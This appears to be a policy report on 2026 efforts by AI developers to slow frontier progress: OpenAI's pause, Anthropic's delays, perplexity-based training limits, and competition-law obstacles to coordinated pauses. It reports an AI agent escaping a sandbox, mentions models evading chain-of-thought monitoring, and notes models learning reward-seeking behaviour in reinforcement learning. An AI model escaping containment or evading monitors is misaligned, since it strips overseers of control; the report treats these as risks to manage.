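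Altman matched the pledge on evaluators and welcomed federal safety standards, but said his company didn't need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from competition law, before acting. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, agreed that progress should slow down. Askell and colleagues thought it would help if companies knew they shared a concern, and by mid-September three of the main competitors had said publicly that they did. None had yet promised to slow down by any particular amount.

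OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment used for training. Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work.

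This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer stopping without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was reacting to a failure in its own systems, and a second escape could have done it far more harm than the pause. A company has much less reason to stop when its model only might be dangerous, or when the evidence of danger comes from another company's model.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

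On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay that no incident had prompted. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

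Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time, the situation in which its February policy makes a delay most likely. Even so, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect was probably this small largely because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals could go on training.

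The company also promised, "as an experiment", to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The shorter wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and the longer one by 126. Both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

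Waiting slows research only slightly because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model makes research three times as fast and the previous one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In 60 days, researchers using the previous model do work that would take 150 days without either model, while the new model would have let them do 180 days' worth. Once they are allowed to use the new model, they make up the missing 30 days' worth in ten days, so the 60-day wait sets them back ten days. The setback is larger if each model is a big improvement on the last.

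Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After reading the offer, he changed the 50 to 85. Anyone who shares his view that the danger is close will want AI development to stop, and a delay of this length will not satisfy them.

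Investors don't seem to have expected a six-week delay to do Anthropic serious harm. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, Parekh writes, citing Reuters. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have welcomed something else in the essay.

### A common limit based on perplexity

If each company fears that its rivals will overtake it, they could all agree to stop at the same point. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* raised the possibility of a similar agreement, in which leading developers would limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. It did not include a way to measure that growth.

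Pachocki proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The more probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity.

In a two-token passage, one model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as for two guesses at 1/4 each, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives both correct tokens a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they also call loss and which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

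OpenAI published these scores for its own models for the first time. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and below about 2.2. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7, close to the better model's score in the example, though he doesn't know what they will be.

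He wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After passing one limit, developers would face another with its own milestone.

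Eight days later, Altman and Brockman made this company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that competition drives progress and keeps power from concentrating, but that there should still be limits on how far AI exceeds human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

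As Constantin points out, the statement didn't name the first limit, anyone to check that developers respect it, or any consequence for a developer that doesn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the statement, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal as it stood, because a company could endorse all of it and still train whatever it liked.

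Publishing the scores was a more concrete step, and Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded "in kind" with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The exchange took no negotiation and was the sort of small, reciprocal disclosure that Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019.

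### Kaplan's objections, and others

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

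Using OpenAI's own graph, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* how little pretraining improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would hardly have affected that progress.

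In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the best of these models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading developers' private models behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. They might not, since companies that can't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

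That shift of effort worries Kaplan too. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment, because a model can learn to do whatever earns a reward instead of what its developers wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Limiting the safer stage of training could therefore push companies towards the more dangerous one.

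He also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example, in which a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot this trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

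Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the word "sunflower" a probability of 1/4. One treats it as a single token, so its loss per token is 1.39. The other splits it into "sun" and "flower" and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its loss per token is 0.69. The lower loss makes the second model look far more advanced, though both predict the word equally well.

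A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic earlier than OpenAI, so each company has a commercial interest in how the measure works. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this by giving both models the same score, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test.

Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that researchers would go on finding better training methods while the limit held. If the limit ended or a company broke it, the company could apply all these methods at once and quickly catch up with the original trend. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. They still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the limit would gain some time and developers could improve the rules later.

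Kaplan, too, would still track the measure, alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what he and Amodei say they fear, but the companies would have to agree on how to measure it, and they'd be measuring their own trade secrets.

### What binds the companies

By early December 2026, the companies had acted alone in a few cases and had proposed much more:

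| Step | Who would take it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training and testing of the most capable models | OpenAI | Done in September |
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | In progress until January |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic | Promised for future models, as an experiment |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | All leading developers | Proposed for legislation |
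| Respect limits based on perplexity and other measures | All leading developers | Proposed, with no figure for the limit |
| Agree on a speed limit with China | Governments | Proposed |

No agreement requires any of the companies to delay a model, and Anthropic can end its own delay or shorten its waiting period at any time. Altman has linked perplexity to the White House Accord, in which developers agreed to establish standards and best practices. But the Accord is voluntary, and a standard for measuring progress wouldn't by itself limit any developer.

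This leaves the most cautious company exposed. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company that cooperates alone gets the worst payoff, and the two companies that delayed in 2026 each did so alone. Each either gave up little or delayed after an accident, as one would expect of companies that didn't trust their rivals to follow.

### Who should set the pace

Some critics object to developers setting the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition can lead to a race to the bottom and that Amodei is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise them if they hindered it.

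Like Gyges, Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are backed by the government and its heavy fines, and without that backing he expects the AI industry to capture its monitors. He thinks it is a mistake to let AI companies shape their own rules, and mentions Lina Khan's argument that the US Federal Trade Commission, which she used to head, could do much more with its existing powers.

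Amodei's November essay partly addresses this by proposing a law based on five principles, including mandatory testing, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a requirement to pace the frontier. A law would also address the exposure problem, since a company that waited 60 days would know that its American rivals had to wait too. But Anthropic would still have outlined the law and suggested its waiting periods, so the proposal doesn't resolve Karpf's point about who writes the rules.

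Others had asked governments to act first. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered tentative ideas for American regulation. OpenAI had written in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the limits for AI, but admitted that it didn't know how to organize this.

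The usual objection to an American law is that it would let China take the lead. This is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause, and the White House also fears that America will lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues respond that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese developers learn from American models and may steal American methods. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

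Lifland wants to go further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want the US to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

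Karpf is probably right that voluntary restraint won't hold once it becomes expensive. But a company that finds its agents escaping from their sandbox can't wait for Congress to act, and in September the decision to stop was OpenAI's alone.

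## Competition law and agreements between developers

In September 2026, OpenAI decided alone to pause its most capable models, which competition law generally allows. An agreement with Anthropic and Google that all three would pause might have been illegal in the United States and the European Union, even if all three were sincerely worried about safety.

### Price wars and pollution

Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end a price war, because customers benefit from the lower prices. But Askell and colleagues compare unsafe AI to pollution, which the public wants companies to cooperate to reduce.

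An agreement can protect the public and still leave customers worse off. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year training new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they all agree to halve their spending, each saves $10 billion a year and none loses customers to the others. The world may well be safer, but users get weaker models than they would have under competition. The more a safety agreement slows product improvements, the more it resembles an agreement among competitors to stop cutting prices.

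### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), a legal researcher, explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*. Companies can't defend such agreements by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private parties can recover three times their losses.

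In Europe the main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. If an agreement has that object, as with limits on output, nobody has to prove that it did any harm. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, applied Article 101 to fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers.

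Companies can still save an agreement by proving that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The rules cover foreign companies whose conduct affects trade in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Companies may struggle to show that a safety agreement meets the requirement about consumers when most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who aren't their customers. Suppose that delaying a model by 60 days costs its users $200 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which only $50 million would have fallen on the users. The public as a whole gains $800 million, but the users lose $150 million. Hua and Belfield note that some lawyers now question the focus on consumers.

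American courts may not accept safety as a defence at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous engineering. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

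### Sharing reports of incidents

An agreement to share incident reports is probably legal in both places if the companies are careful about what they include. A developer might tell its rivals that an agent escaped through a particular fault in its sandbox and explain how to fix it. The rivals could then make their own systems safer without learning anything about the developer's commercial plans. But if the report also said that the new model would come out in June instead of March, a rival hurrying to launch in April would have less reason to rush. According to Hua and Belfield, European law treats exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about a competitor's behaviour as restrictive by object.

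Developers can avoid most of this risk by leaving launch dates, prices and customers out of what they share. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed a neutral organization to protect companies' identities, and it could remove these details too.

The United States also has a useful precedent in a 2015 law that exempts companies from competition law when they share information about cybersecurity threats. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers some research on AI safety, but recommends that Congress add AI explicitly or pass a similar law. The existing wording would probably fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face much better than a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

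Competition law also conflicts with the research on cooperation at a deeper level. A developer in a stag hunt is careful only if it is confident that its rivals will be too, whereas Article 101, as Hua and Belfield describe it, is meant to keep competitors uncertain about one another. A developer can often be sure of its rivals' precautions without knowing their commercial plans, but when the precaution is a delay, knowing about it means knowing about those plans.

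### Adopting a common test before release

A common test is also easy to defend if each developer publishes its results and decides for itself what to do about them. Customers who couldn't judge a model's safety can then compare models, which gives developers more reason to compete on safety. Felstead notes that American law already applies the rule of reason to bodies that develop technical standards. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection of unsigned opinions from specialists in competition law, one expert thinks a standards body could deal with safety concerns without any change in the law.

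The design of the test matters, however. A $30 million test takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $30 billion, but 30% for one that earns $100 million. If a $3 million test would find the same faults, the expensive one restricts competition more than necessary and would probably fail the European conditions. Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" of large developers was partly about who would write such standards. Another U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures.

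The legal risk also rises if the developers promise one another not to release a model that fails the test. That promise makes the test more useful, since a developer in a hurry could otherwise ignore a bad result. But it is an agreement to keep products off the market, which a court might see as a restriction on output.

### Agreeing not to train beyond a limit

An agreement not to train models beyond a stated limit carries the greatest legal risk, because it restricts what the companies develop and sell. Felstead thinks an American court could find an agreed pause illegal *per se*. Under European law, a limit on output is restrictive by object. European guidelines also list slower innovation among the possible harms of joint research.

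The companies could argue that, under a training limit, each could still sell as much access to its existing models as it liked. They could also point out that the Supreme Court has declined to apply the *per se* rule where judges had little experience of an arrangement, or where an industry couldn't offer its product without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Judges have had little experience of limits on AI training, but AI companies can make their product without such limits.

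The risk depends on how the companies arrange the limit. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways developers might pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses each under American law.

| Arrangement | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
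| Pausing contract | Developers promise one another to pause when any of their models fails | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Lower than for a contract, but still substantial |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes developers pause | None under competition law |

The features that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge in court. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating all help to prove that the companies had an agreement. Most of the research on cooperation has been about adding these features. A vague understanding is harder to prove, but it also gives a developer less reason to believe that its rivals will stop.

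Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the companies would still have to overcome the precedent set by the engineers' case. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. That is plausible, but a company's lawyers would be taking a large risk by relying on it.

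### Rules for engineers instead of companies

Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on the windfall clause, looked for a legal way for the AI industry to refuse to build dangerous systems. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) starts from the fact that professions such as engineering often restrict competition through their standards. The Supreme Court has held that courts should judge some of these standards under the rule of reason, even though they would otherwise be illegal *per se*.

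To qualify, a standard must come from a professional body, must not directly affect prices or output, and must try to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing less than the professionals they hire. O'Keefe suggests that a rule against building unsafe AI might meet these conditions if it came from an association of AI engineers comparable to the American Medical Association. An engineer could then refuse a dangerous project on professional grounds, and the employer would struggle to find another member willing to do it.

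Askell and colleagues describe customers who can't judge the safety of an AI model, which is the kind of market failure O'Keefe's argument requires. European law has a rough parallel, which Hua and Belfield mention in a footnote. The European Court of Justice once allowed a restrictive rule because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession, although that rule had some public authority behind it.

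O'Keefe claims only that lawyers could reasonably argue for the rule of reason, not that they would win. The engineers' society that lost in 1978 was a professional body too, and it also cited safety. Its rule restricted bidding on price, and O'Keefe's second condition excludes such restrictions. A rule against releasing models that fail a safety test might meet that condition, but a numerical cap on training looks much more like a limit on output.

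AI engineers would also need a professional body with the power to discipline them. Sharma (2025) proposes making them obtain licences to build commercial AI products, develop technical and ethical standards together, and police themselves. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* cites the example of doctors, whose professional standards courts can use to decide whether someone is liable for harm. But licensing would require legislation, and a legislature willing to pass it could require the safety tests instead.

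### Helping a rival under the Charter clause

OpenAI can promise on its own to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, but it can't assist that rival without the rival's consent. Felstead therefore thinks that carrying out the clause might lead OpenAI into an illegal agreement to restrict output. Hua and Belfield warn that developers could break European law much sooner, because an agreement between two of them to be bound by such clauses may itself be an infringement, even if neither acts on it.

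In Europe, public announcements alone can raise competition law concerns. In a 2016 investigation of shipping companies, the European Commission took the preliminary view that they had broken Article 101 by announcing future price increases, even without a direct agreement or secret contact. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt similar clauses. Greg Brockman's 2019 call for matching promises came close to what they warn against.

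If OpenAI decided on its own to move its staff from building AGI to safety research, there would be no agreement to challenge. Joint research with the leading developer is riskier, but European law has a block exemption that approves certain categories of research agreement in advance, provided the companies meet limits on market share and avoid certain forbidden restrictions. A full merger might need approval from the European authorities, and in the United States the Clayton Act forbids mergers that harm competition. A merger between the two leading developers would be an obvious candidate for a challenge.

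Hua and Belfield recommend starting cooperation early, involving many developers and keeping the assisting company's AI work going, for example by shifting it towards safety. However, in the earlier example with a third company close behind, OpenAI achieved much more in the model by strengthening the leader than by only stopping, and strengthening the leader is also the option most likely to run into competition law.

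### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Felstead reports that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

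In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked them for more certainty about standards and safety testing in a comment titled *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. In mid-November, most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for guidance but opposed a formal exemption.

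Congress had considered an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei published his pacing plan. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. In September, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would have to permit the talks but not join them.

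On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents, and doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

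The plaintiffs' case is difficult because American courts don't treat it as a conspiracy when competitors merely watch and copy one another, and because the companies' public statements contained no specific limits. The most helpful fact for the plaintiffs is probably a statement by OpenAI's Chris Lehane that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That is fairly harmless if they were discussing tests, but much more serious if they were discussing how fast to train new models.

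The case could discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose. If slower progress cost ten million subscribers $5 a month for six months, their losses would be $300 million and triple damages would be $900 million. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Several of the Chamber's experts recommend this, and it is quicker than legislation. But the letter wouldn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The White House Accord probably doesn't help much either, because it is voluntary and competition law exempts only conduct that a government requires.

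An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions for an exemption. Constantin reports that only the guidance on sustainability offers competitors some protection when they set standards together. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $5 billion for an agreement that the US government had approved. A European law requiring every developer to delay or test its models would avoid the problem, because the developers would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement.

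### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They think the companies are using safety as a pretext, and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The Trump administration also criticized the request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request goes well beyond the permission to talk that Amodei had sought.

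The cartel objection applies even if the companies are sincere. In the example of the four developers, each saves $10 billion whether or not it cares about safety. The leading company also keeps its lead, and all four have a reason to prolong the slowdown after the danger has passed. Even a company that believes its own warnings could therefore be a bad judge of when to end the slowdown.

An independent chair could deal with part of this by setting the agenda, keeping a record and stopping anyone who mentions prices or launch dates. Developers could then discuss faults and tests without an exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. It describes several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection. But if developers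 agree at a meeting to limit training, the meeting's rules can't make that agreement legal.

One reply to the cartel objection is that these companies are too competitive to form a cartel. Hoffman (2026) argues in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doesn't want to join one. If Meta keeps training at full speed, the others can't sell customers weaker models for long. This makes a cartel less likely, but Meta would undermine a sincere slowdown in the same way.

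Felstead suggests a narrower exemption. A 1993 law already protects many joint research ventures from the *per se* rule and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Under the proposal, Congress would allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. This would meet much of the cartel objection, since companies would gain little from a pause that ended once they had fixed the fault. But it would also exclude much of what Amodei wants, because a general slowdown in AI progress doesn't respond to any one fault and has no obvious end.

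Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if the exemption is meant to last only until a law takes effect. If Congress required all developers to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, they would not need an agreement with one another to do so. Ferguson's suspicion would be reasonable if a company still wanted a broad exemption then.
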